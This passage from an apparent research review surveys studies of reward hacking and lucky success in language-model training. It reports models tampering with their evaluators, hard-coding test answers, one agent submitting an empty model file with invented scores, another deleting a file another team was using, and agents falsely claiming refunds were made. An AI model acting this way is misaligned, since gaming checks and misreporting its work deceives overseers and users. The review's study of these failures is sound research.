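where h is the probability of an honest verdict. With the same success rate and payoffs, the push at h = 0.05 is about a fifth of the push at h = 0.5. The early collapse had made honest attempts rare, which slowed the recovery even after the incentive had reversed. This is a mild case of a policy that hardly samples the alternative. The runs with a generous phase also had 200 more steps of training in total, so longer training might have closed the gap.

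On the easier version, Bottman and Oblomkov ran the generous phase once with the checker and once with the lottery. With the checker, honesty stayed at 89% or above after the reward was cut. The lottery run ended the generous phase with a 76% success rate, and after the same cut its honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. One run of each is weak evidence, but it suggests that the generous phase helped mainly by improving skill.

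### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that answers DERIVABLE to every problem may have lost the ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart, or it may still be able to tell them apart but no longer act on the difference. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the original model's activations at the end of the prompt. The probe classified 99% of new problems correctly. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten collapsed models.

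The probe still scored a randomly chosen derivable problem above a randomly chosen underivable one 92–99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the scores of underivable problems had risen so far that its original cutoff classed 55–98% of them as derivable. New probes fitted to the collapsed models classified at least 97.5% of problems correctly.

Training had therefore not erased the distinction. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the model still represents the truth but no longer reports it, meaning that training changed its policy but not its belief. The probe is less decisive about belief, because the true answer and the answer the original model was about to give were almost always the same, and a probe fitted to that model can't separate them. If the probe partly measures the coming answer, a general shift towards DERIVABLE would raise the scores of underivable problems without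 changing their order, which is what happened.

The probe also tests only facts about single problems, not what the model represents about how its environment works. A collapsed model might, for example, represent the checker as stricter than it is.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose strategies in simulated settings with written rules, in areas such as finance and immigration. A second language model worked out the consequences of each plan and scored the plan. Given two plans, Qwen could not reliably predict which one the second model would score higher. A model can apparently learn strategies that earn reward without being able to predict the reward, although its activations may contain information that it doesn't use in such a test.

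Wu and Tang examined the activations of two small models as they learned to tamper with the program that evaluated their code. They extracted directions in the activations for "shortcut", "deception" and "evaluation awareness" from pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. Reinforcement learning barely changed these directions (their cosine similarity with the originals was at least 0.99), but the models' coding attempts scored higher on the shortcut direction as tampering increased. Evaluation awareness, the concept most relevant to a world model, had a weaker and less consistent link with tampering. None of the three directions measures a model's predictions of what its evaluator will accept. A more direct test would compare those predictions, before and after training, with what the evaluator does accept.

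### Exploits that survive a patch

Patching one exploit often leads to another. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the software wrote a rule against each loophole strategy that succeeded and added the rule to the next prompt. Plans that broke a rule received no reward. Many of these rules blocked only a shallow version of a loophole, and training went on to produce subtler versions without stabilizing.

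The reward is enough to explain this. Outcomes were scored the same way throughout, and a permitted plan earned an extra 0.5 if it beat the best score so far, so training in effect rewarded finding new loopholes. The experiment shows what happens when a patch doesn't fix the reward, but it can't show whether a model would keep a habit that was no longer rewarded.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a simpler version of the same problem. Training rewarded both hacks that a detector could catch and hacks that it could not. After training with a penalty on detected hacks, the policies had a high rate of undetectable ones.

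In their tampering experiments, Wu and Tang varied how easily the model could earn reward honestly. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems and gave them access to the evaluator without suggesting that they use it. Both models tried to tamper from the first steps, mostly without success. After about ten steps they shifted to solving the problems, but honest solutions remained rare. From about step 25 the models went back to tampering, using a method that worked this time, and tampering soon became their dominant strategy. All five random seeds for each model followed this pattern.

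With easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still went back to tampering. The researchers also capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update. With lower caps, both models went back to tampering sooner. Because the researchers directly varied the reward for honest solving, this is good evidence that the models went back to tampering because of how its reward compared with the reward for honest solving.

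The early decline shows that a common behaviour can fade within about ten steps when it earns little reward. Reward had not yet reinforced this behaviour, though, so an established habit might take longer to fade. The return shows that a behaviour that has almost disappeared from the rollouts can come back when the incentives change, which matters for anyone testing a repair.

### Habits that spread to other tasks

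In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether hacking spreads beyond the task where it was rewarded. They turned an arithmetic puzzle into a small coding task, which a model could pass either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files that define and check it. Before reinforcement learning, they trained models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% were hacks. *Checking the Checkers* counts only two of the six models trained this way as going on to hack heavily.

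The transfer test used HumanEval, a set of programming problems not used in training. Another language model judged whether the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of hacks rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after reinforcement learning on the puzzle. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. Part of these increases came from the example solutions. In Qwen3-8B, however, the share was still only 3% after the examples and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning.

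The hacks also took a different form on HumanEval, where the models hard-coded the expected answers to the visible tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to disable the check on the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that a general tendency to exploit the reward had carried over, rather than one technique.

Their measure counts hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests, so the rate can rise without any additional hacks. If 76 honest solutions and 4 hacks pass, the rate is 5%. If training on the puzzle damages the model's coding and only 16 honest solutions pass, along with the same 4 hacks, the rate is 20%. But when the researchers penalised hacking during training on the puzzle, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HumanEval fell from 38% to as low as 15%. That supports their view that learning to hack the puzzle caused much of the increase.

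This design can isolate generalisation, because training never rewarded hacks on HumanEval. It can't show how long the hacking would survive further training on HumanEval. The penalties don't show that either, because they applied from the start of reinforcement learning and so test only whether hacking can be prevented.

The penalties also depend on the model solving some tasks honestly. Suppose a hack earns 0.5, an honest solution 1 and a failure 0. In a group with two hacks and six failures, the mean reward is 0.125, so training still reinforces the hacks, which score above it. With four honest solutions, two hacks and two failures, the mean is 0.625 and training discourages the hacks.

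A habit can spread to problems where it probably lowers reward. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a model answering school-level word problems got 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and about −9.4 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more than 90% likely to be right. After training, the models from two runs said "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. On many of these, answering would probably have earned more. The habit seems to have spread from problems where abstaining did earn more. Answers disappeared from the training rollouts between steps 40 and 80, and after that training had no answers to reward, so it couldn't correct the habit. Generalisation and the loss of alternative responses both contributed, and this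 experiment's design can't separate their effects.

An agent can repeat a strategy without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games. Once an agent had used a planted exploit, it almost always used it again. Its weights had not changed, so it repeated the exploit because of the record of earlier games in its context. Without that record, an agent with the same weights would be no more likely to use the exploit than it was in its first game.

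### How fast a habit fades

Some researchers have fixed a flawed reward and reported what happened next, but they usually have not reported how often the same model still tried the old strategy as training continued.

*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent learned to overwhelm the language model judging its actions. Adding a check on style prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments. Unless those experiments continued with the same agent, they show only that the new check is harder to exploit, not that a model unlearned the exploit.

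*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) found that coding agents were copying from reference solutions left in their environment by mistake. In one early run, agents did this in 12.3% of all attempts at one type of task and in 42.8% of the rewarded attempts. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. After a repair like this, successful exploits of the old leaks fall to zero at once, even if agents keep looking for them, so only a count of the searches would show whether the habit lasted.

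Lenient grading of invalid tool use had also contributed to repeated reward collapses on another type of task. Zhang and colleagues then introduced stricter checks, shorter attempts and zero reward for malformed calls, and training was stable for 100 steps. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell which one helped, and a stable reward is only indirect evidence that the old behaviour had gone.

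The experiments in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) are closer to what is needed. A language model's reward rose while its correctness fell, and correcting the checker's errors through audits reversed the trend. We would expect this if the model's errors persisted because they earned reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a theoretical guarantee for a method that repairs a reward in stages. Under the paper's assumptions, once the best policy for the repaired reward stops changing, that policy does at least as well as a trusted reference policy. Training may still not reach that policy if the model never samples the better behaviour.

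The best measurements of how quickly a learned strategy can be undone come from Bottman and Oblomkov's runs in which honesty began to earn more reward than bluffing partway through. In one run on the logic task, a model that bluffed on almost all underivable problems largely reversed in 40 steps, going from 6% honest at step 80 to 81% at step 120. Recovery was slower on code. Phi-3.5-mini recognised 7% of buggy programs at step 40 and 49% at step 200, in a run where honest attempts earned 25% more reward on average than bluffs at the original success rate.

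Other runs never recovered. In the three collapsed runs of the other coding model, only three to five of roughly 1,350 sampled answers to buggy programs tried to demonstrate a bug. At that rate, 2–3% of groups of eight answers would contain such an attempt. Because bluffing still earned more reward in all three runs, these seemingly permanent collapses don't show that a habit can persist just because the alternative is rare. Testing that would require training a collapsed model further with honesty rewarded more than bluffing, which none of the runs did.

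## Studies of released agents

Most of the training experiments so far used small models and lasted a few hundred updates. Released agents are larger and work on tasks with dozens of steps. Researchers can examine how these agents succeed, but they usually can't see the training runs or test earlier versions of the models.

### Lucky passes on software tasks

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fix real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where tests decide whether a fix works. Eight models produced 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks. The paper calls a pass lucky if the agent reached it through a poor process, such as retrying without diagnosing the failure or never checking its fix.

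A program applies this definition by scoring each run from 0 to 100. For each task, it merges other passing runs into a map of known routes to a solution. Half of the score depends on how much of the closest route the run covered and how steadily it moved from exploring the code to editing and then testing. Most of the rest comes from further comparisons with the map, and passing adds 10 points. A passing run is lucky if it scores below 47, which roughly means that it looks like a failing run. The cutoff comes from a pilot study, where a similar score best separated passing runs from failing ones at about that value.

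By this measure 122 passes (10.7%) were lucky. Sahoo and colleagues sorted them into five categories:

| Category | Lucky passes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | The agent made repeated, disorderly attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix passed because the tests had gaps |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a quick fix and did not test it |
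| Divergent but valid | 15 | The agent used an unusual approach that works |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent took a very long, unfocused route |

The incomplete fixes, which make up 3.6% of all passes, are closest to coincidental success, since they would fail more thorough tests. The 15 divergent runs are not lucky in the ordinary sense, and an untested fix can still be a good one. Brute force is harder to classify because trial and error carries over to other tasks when attempts take little effort and can be undone, but may fail badly otherwise.

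The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Some of this spread may come from the scoring. An agent with unusual working habits will match the map less well, and in a test on one task, the choice of runs merged into the map explained 64% of the variance in scores. Seven annotators (five people and two language models) agreed closely on whether single actions were exploration, editing or testing, but they did not check whether the passes labelled lucky were actually lucky. The share of lucky passes also depends on the tasks, since ten of the 47 account for 63% of them.

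Sahoo and colleagues point out that developers often build training sets by keeping every run that passed. Lucky passes then become examples to imitate, just as GRPO gives a lucky rollout full reward. The researchers did not train a model on such a set, so the size of any resulting harm is unknown.

### Successes that break the rules

Rates are much higher when researchers count broken rules instead of disorderly work. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models as customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. They used the benchmark τ-bench, in which a run's success depends mainly on whether the database ends in the right state. They call a success corrupt if the agent failed at least one of six checks. The checks cover whether the agent obeyed company policy, described that policy correctly, reported data correctly, did what it claimed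 to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Corrupt share of successes, shop | Corrupt share of successes, airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 56% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 76% | 78% |

GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model. Most false alarms were differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". They read only flagged cases, so they couldn't tell how many breaches GPT-5 missed or whether it judged its own runs more leniently.

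A successful run that breaches procedure may not have succeeded by luck. If an agent refunds a ticket without checking whether the customer qualifies, and the customer does, the success is coincidental, because the same behaviour would give the wrong result for a customer who doesn't qualify. If the agent instead checks properly, issues the refund and then misstates the rule on baggage, the misstatement is a fault, but it played no part in the success. In a third case, an agent never asks for a required confirmation, but skipping that step may leave the database correct every time. The benchmark rewards all three runs equally, and Cao and colleagues count all three as corrupt.

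Faults like the misstated baggage rule seem to be common. In the airline cases, false statements about policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. A false statement to a customer usually isn't the reason the database ended up correct, although it might be if it persuaded the customer to drop a request.

Cao and colleagues found a few plainly accidental successes. The simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried it out. Some of these runs passed anyway. They also note that their method can't detect an agent that acts correctly because of faulty reasoning. The 27–78% range therefore includes many successes that weren't due to luck and omits some lucky ones.

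### Two models from one base

Neither study compares models with different amounts of outcome training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer by testing two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pre-training. DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V3 mainly on example answers, but applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both models worked on multi-step computing tasks that they could complete honestly or by exploiting a weakness in the set-up.

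| Tasks | Exploit rate, V3 | Exploit rate, R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log forensics | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Performance optimisation | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Reconstruction from several files | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| All standard tasks | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| Harder versions | 3.9% | 22.3% |

The 95% intervals for the overall rates on standard tasks are 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero, a difference far larger than sampling error would explain. In one of the exploits the benchmark counted, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small model and report how well it performed. R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that the script never loaded the model. It then submitted an empty model file with plausible invented scores. This trick works whenever the checker has the same gap, so it is reward hacking rather than luck.

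Thaman cautions that the two models differ in their whole post-training, not only in reinforcement learning, and describes V3's as focused on supervised examples, though it may also have included reinforcement learning. Those examples may have taught V3 to follow the intent of an instruction. R1-Zero's training skipped them, so R1-Zero's higher rate could come from that omission as well as from the behavior its training rewarded. R1-Zero also reasons at length before acting, which gives it more chances to notice an exploit.

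Comparisons within other companies show the same pattern. GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while OpenAI's reasoning models ranged from 6.8% to 11.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits on the standard tasks, even though, according to Thaman, their training also included reinforcement learning. If that is right, models trained on outcomes can still have very low exploit rates, at least on tasks of ordinary difficulty. On the harder versions, the two models' rates were 1.8% and 1.2%.

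### The current spread

Newer models vary even more in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

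| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These tests measure cheating, which is different from succeeding by coincidence. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. Deleting files reliably frees space, so the strategy did not work by luck. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules prohibit.

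The highest rate in the table is nearly 80 times the lowest. The three Gemini models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so differences between companies can't explain the whole spread. The tracker doesn't show which differences in training, size or instructions are responsible.

### Luck in written memory

A chance outcome can also affect how an agent handles later tasks without any training. Some agents write a lesson after each run and read it before the next. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such lessons lead agents to form habits from chance outcomes, and publicly registered the design and analysis plan before collecting the data.

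The study used 256 synthetic worlds, each with a recurring task and two tools. A log gave each tool's record over the last 180 to 365 runs, in which the better tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. The experiment then went through three steps:

1. A script described a previous run that used either the better or the worse tool, and assigned it a success or a passing fault.
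2. A model wrote a lesson from that run.
3. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the previous result and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run. The memory item was either the lesson or something else, such as an irrelevant fact.

In a sample world from the study, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%), compared with a 60.4% success rate for the other tool. One more result should hardly matter, since another failure would only lower the better tool's rate to 83.8%.

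Averaged over 11 model endpoints (models as served by particular providers), sessions chose the worse tool at these rates:

| Previous run | With the lesson | With an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The main measure is how much more the outcome mattered with the lesson than with the irrelevant fact. The difference was (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points after the better tool (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6) and (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 points after the worse one. An unlucky failure therefore turned some agents against the better tool, much as people rated a physician's decision lower when the patient died. Lucky successes hardly made agents favor the worse tool.

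The first effect was +0.042 in worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent, and +0.181 in worlds where it did not. Some of the effect in the second group is not clearly an error, because a recent failure there might have suggested a continuing fault. The effect also varied by model: it was +0.352 for Qwen 3.8 Max, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the four conditions used to measure it.

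The near-zero result for lucky success bears most directly on the worry about coincidence, and Nakayashiki interprets it narrowly. The registered conclusion is only that the effect is below 0.10, which does not show that lucky lessons are harmless. It also does not cover harm that a lesson causes equally whatever the outcome. For one endpoint, DeepSeek V4 Pro, sessions chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds after reading a lesson from that tool's lucky success, and in none after reading the irrelevant fact.

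The design may also have made lucky success look safer than it is. After a failure, the model was instructed to write about why the run had failed and how to prevent that, which presupposes a mistake. With one neutral instruction for both outcomes, the 11.6% fell to 3.1%. After a lucky success, the log itself contained reasons not to repeat the choice. In the scripts, the agent also gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one. Each session included only one lesson, so the study didn't test what happens when several lucky lessons accumulate.

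The log is also the clearest difference between this process and reinforcement learning. In every session, the agent could check its lesson against hundreds of earlier runs, but policy gradient has no such record. A lucky success might have more influence in training than it had here, but we can't determine that from this experiment.

### Cause, growth and confidence

A released model's behaviour is weak evidence about its training, because the situation can greatly change that behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When such agents moved to a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. As with the Wordle agents, the weights never changed,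 so someone who saw only the second problem could easily mistake the effect of recent experience for a habit learned in training.

These studies also don't show whether a habit grew during training. To test that, researchers would need to run the same tests on versions of a model saved during a single training run. Comparing successive releases is a poor substitute. The share of lucky passes was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the two models may differ in many ways besides the length of their training. Comparing Thaman's rates for older models with Gray Swan's for newer ones is also unreliable, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

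There is even less evidence on confidence. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs and found that in 616 (36%) the agent ended by claiming success, for instance by announcing a refund it had never made. The share was 45–47% for airline and shop tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. These agents sounded sure when they were wrong, but a confident closing message is not a stated probability, and all of these runs had failed, whereas lucky passes and corrupt successes are runs that succeeded. Neither Sahoo and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues measured how confident the agents were that they were right, so it is unknown whether agents are as sure of a lucky success as of a sound one.

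## Trials of rewards that check the reasoning

Several research groups have trained models with rewards that depend on the reasoning as well as the final answer. This made correct answers with flawed reasoning less common, usually with no loss of accuracy. However, another language model generally checks the reasoning, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

### A penalty for flawed positives

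Ding and colleagues tested a penalty after their audit. Qwen3-32B was too slow to read every rollout during training, so they used it to teach a smaller judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Qwen3-32B marked the first invalid step in solutions with correct answers. They kept only the solutions on which three separate readings agreed, and trained the smaller model to find the same steps.

A judge that only has to say "flawed" or "sound" can also be right by luck, so the researchers reduced its reward in proportion to how far the step it chose was from the step marked as the first error. If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 4 and the judge picks step 7, it loses 0.3. The trained judge missed 8.6% of flaws, and 12.5% of its reports were false alarms, slightly better than Qwen3-32B.

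In the main trial, a sound solution with a correct answer earned +1, a wrong answer −1, and a flawed positive 0 (the usual +1 minus a penalty of 1). If s is the share of sound rollouts in a group and w the share of wrong ones, the mean reward is s − w, and a flawed positive has an advantage of

(w − s) ÷ standard deviation

This is positive while wrong rollouts outnumber sound ones and becomes negative once sound ones outnumber wrong ones. The table shows the values for groups of eight rollouts that each contain two flawed positives.

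| Sound | Flawed | Wrong | Flawed positive, ordinary reward | Flawed positive, with penalty | Sound solution, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | +1.73 | +1.73 | none in group |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | +1.29 | +0.71 | +2.12 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | +0.77 | 0 | +1.15 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | +0.38 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

In the top row the penalty has no effect, because the group contains only two different rewards and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. This fits the design of Ding and colleagues, who want flawed positives to serve as stepping stones early on, but it also means that a single lucky success on a hard problem still gets the full +2.65. The penalty makes the most difference in the bottom row, where the ordinary reward gives no update, as on the problems that Wen and colleagues' model had mastered with some flaws remaining.

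Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty:

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, with penalty | Flawed share of correct answers, ordinary reward | Flawed share, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

On AIME 2024, correct answers with sound reasoning rose from about 33 to 39 per 100 attempts, while correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 6 to 3. The penalty had the least effect on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where guessing is easiest. The model was trained only on mathematics problems, so what it learned about avoiding bad derivations apparently carried over only weakly to science.

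Qwen3-32B measured these shares of flawed reasoning and had also labelled the data for the judge that set the rewards, so the policy may partly have learned to avoid whatever Qwen3-32B marks as flawed. The paper's manual check found unreliable reasoning in 15 of 60 correct answers from the model trained without the penalty and in 9 of 60 from the model trained with it. That agrees with the table, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.

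Larger penalties worked better on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With a penalty of λ, flawed positives start to lose probability once the ratio of sound to wrong rollouts passes 2/λ − 1. The model scored 32.1 with no penalty, 34.6 when this threshold was 2, 36.8 when it was 1 and 39.6 when it was 1/2. The formula gives penalties of 2/3, 1 and 4/3 for these thresholds. The paper's table lists 1/3 and −1/3 instead of 2/3 and 4/3, but those are the rewards left after the penalty. The judge added less than 20% to training time.

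### Rubrics for each problem

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, a list of criteria that any valid method could meet. A rubric might require the solver to confirm that a divisor isn't zero or, to catch miracle steps, to show how each step follows from the last. Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics from 0 to 10, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned to reproduce the scores. During reinforcement learning, the reward was this smaller model's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

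A rubric makes judging easier because it specifies what to look for. The rubric model detected flawed positives with an F1 score of 0.69 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is the best score). Qwen3-4B with only a general list of typical flaws scored 0.55, and a model that grades individual steps scored 0.38. Still, 17.6% of the solutions that the rubric model gave full marks were flawed.

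Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with each reward. They compared the results on Verified Pass@1024, the equivalent of CoT-Pass@K for 1,024 attempts, with Gemini as the judge. On AIME 2024 it was 26.7% after outcome training and 62.6% after rubric training. Ordinary Pass@1024 was also higher, at 83.9% against 57.9%. The mix of flaws changed too:

| Type of flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
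|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Irrelevant errors | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps are among the flaws that most resemble luck, so their 71% fall is good evidence that changing the reward can suppress coincidental success. Irrelevant errors increased, probably because the rubric-trained model wrote longer solutions, which left more room for slips. Longer solutions were slightly less likely to pass the verifier (a correlation of −0.24).

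The main weakness is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and verified the results. Human annotators found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. But as Mang and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from using rubrics and how much from a stronger model's knowledge. Unlike the old reward, the new one also gives partial credit, which could have helped by itself.

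Partial credit for good reasoning can reward persuasive wrong answers. *SEVA* (2026), a method for training fact-checking models, gives a reward of about 1.13 for a correct label with good reasoning, 0.63 for a wrong label with good reasoning and 0.28 for a correct label with poor reasoning. A lucky guess therefore earns less than half as much as a persuasive wrong answer.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found that partial credit made a model more overconfident than an all-or-nothing reward did. The model had to find an object that satisfies the hypotheses of a false mathematical statement but violates its conclusion. It succeeded almost equally often with partial credit (50.2%) and with the all-or-nothing reward (49.7%). When it failed, the version trained on partial credit more often proposed an object that refuted nothing, while the other version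 more often abstained. The paper attributes this difference to one term in its reward, so other kinds of partial credit may not have the same effect.

### Rewards for reasoning that the model uses

Judging the written reasoning helps little if the model doesn't use it, so Yu and colleagues tried adding one of their two measures, causal importance or sufficiency, to the outcome reward. Each worked best with a weight of 1. At that weight, the sufficiency reward gives a correct answer a total of 2 if the reasoning is sufficient and 1 if it isn't. A wrong answer with sufficient reasoning also earns 1.

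Training on either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Outcome-only training finished slightly ahead of the causal-importance reward in one plot, but further runs suggested the difference was not robust. The added rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the model started near zero accuracy, since they contain no information about how to solve the task.

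A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested for this by deleting every paraphrase of the question from the reasoning and measuring sufficiency again. The gains remained, which resolved most of the concern.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. A model that writes "cancel the sixes in 16/64" and relies on that step could do well on both. These rewards make a model's method easier to see, which would help in judging whether it is sound, but they don't discourage an unsound method that the model states openly.

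Training on worked examples first had a similar effect without a new reward. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model on explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini before ordinary outcome training. Sufficiency ended at about 0.75 with 512 examples and at less than 0.1 with none. Accuracy levelled off at around 0.3 without examples and finished between roughly 0.5 and 0.63 in the runs with more examples.

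### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes do more harm when the policy can learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies, reports that random mistakes mostly slow learning down. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another study, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

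Model judges tend to accept wrong answers, which is more dangerous than rejecting right ones. On MATH-500, one language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, whereas a rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10.4% of right ones. A judge can also become less accurate as the policy changes. When a weak judge scored medical answers against rubrics, the share of its newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training, although a strong judge showed no such trend. Mang and colleagues fixed their scorer before training began, and they warn that it may undervalue new kinds of valid reasoning.

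In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems and rewarded it only with scores from a model that rates reasoning steps, without checking its answers. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and about 43% of the gain in reward came from style. Rewards from one step-scoring model encouraged elaborate but flawed arguments, while those from another encouraged very short ones that avoided errors by saying almost nothing. A model this small could not have solved many AIME problems anyway, but it learned to write reasoning that the scoring model rated as sound.

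Ding and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in a side experiment. When they rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error, the policy began to skip steps it was unsure of, and progress stalled after early gains. Their final penalty limits what the policy can gain by getting flawed reasoning past the judge, because a wrong answer gets −1 however good its reasoning looks. If the judge misses every flaw, the result is ordinary outcome training. Mistakenly flagging errors in sound solutions does more damage, because it takes reward away from them.

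*VeriGate* (2026) gives the answer check even more control. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it uses a step-scoring model only when every rollout in a group fails, which avoids the hacking that occurs when that model sets the whole reward. But if even one rollout passes by luck, the step-scoring model isn't used, and that rollout gets its full advantage.

Formal proof can replace the judge's opinion in some logic tasks. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards a model for proofs that a program can check, though the program does not verify every step written in ordinary language.

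### Predicting which flaw the policy will exploit

A judge may have many blind spots that a policy never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could tell in advance which one it would exploit first. Their judges compared a final answer with a reference, and the flaws were crude, such as accepting a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. They predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure:

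exposure = responses per step × share that use the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest judge acceptance rate was exploited first in 6 of the 12, and the pattern the policy used most often at the start was exploited first in 2. The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems, where each accepted exploit got about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy ones.

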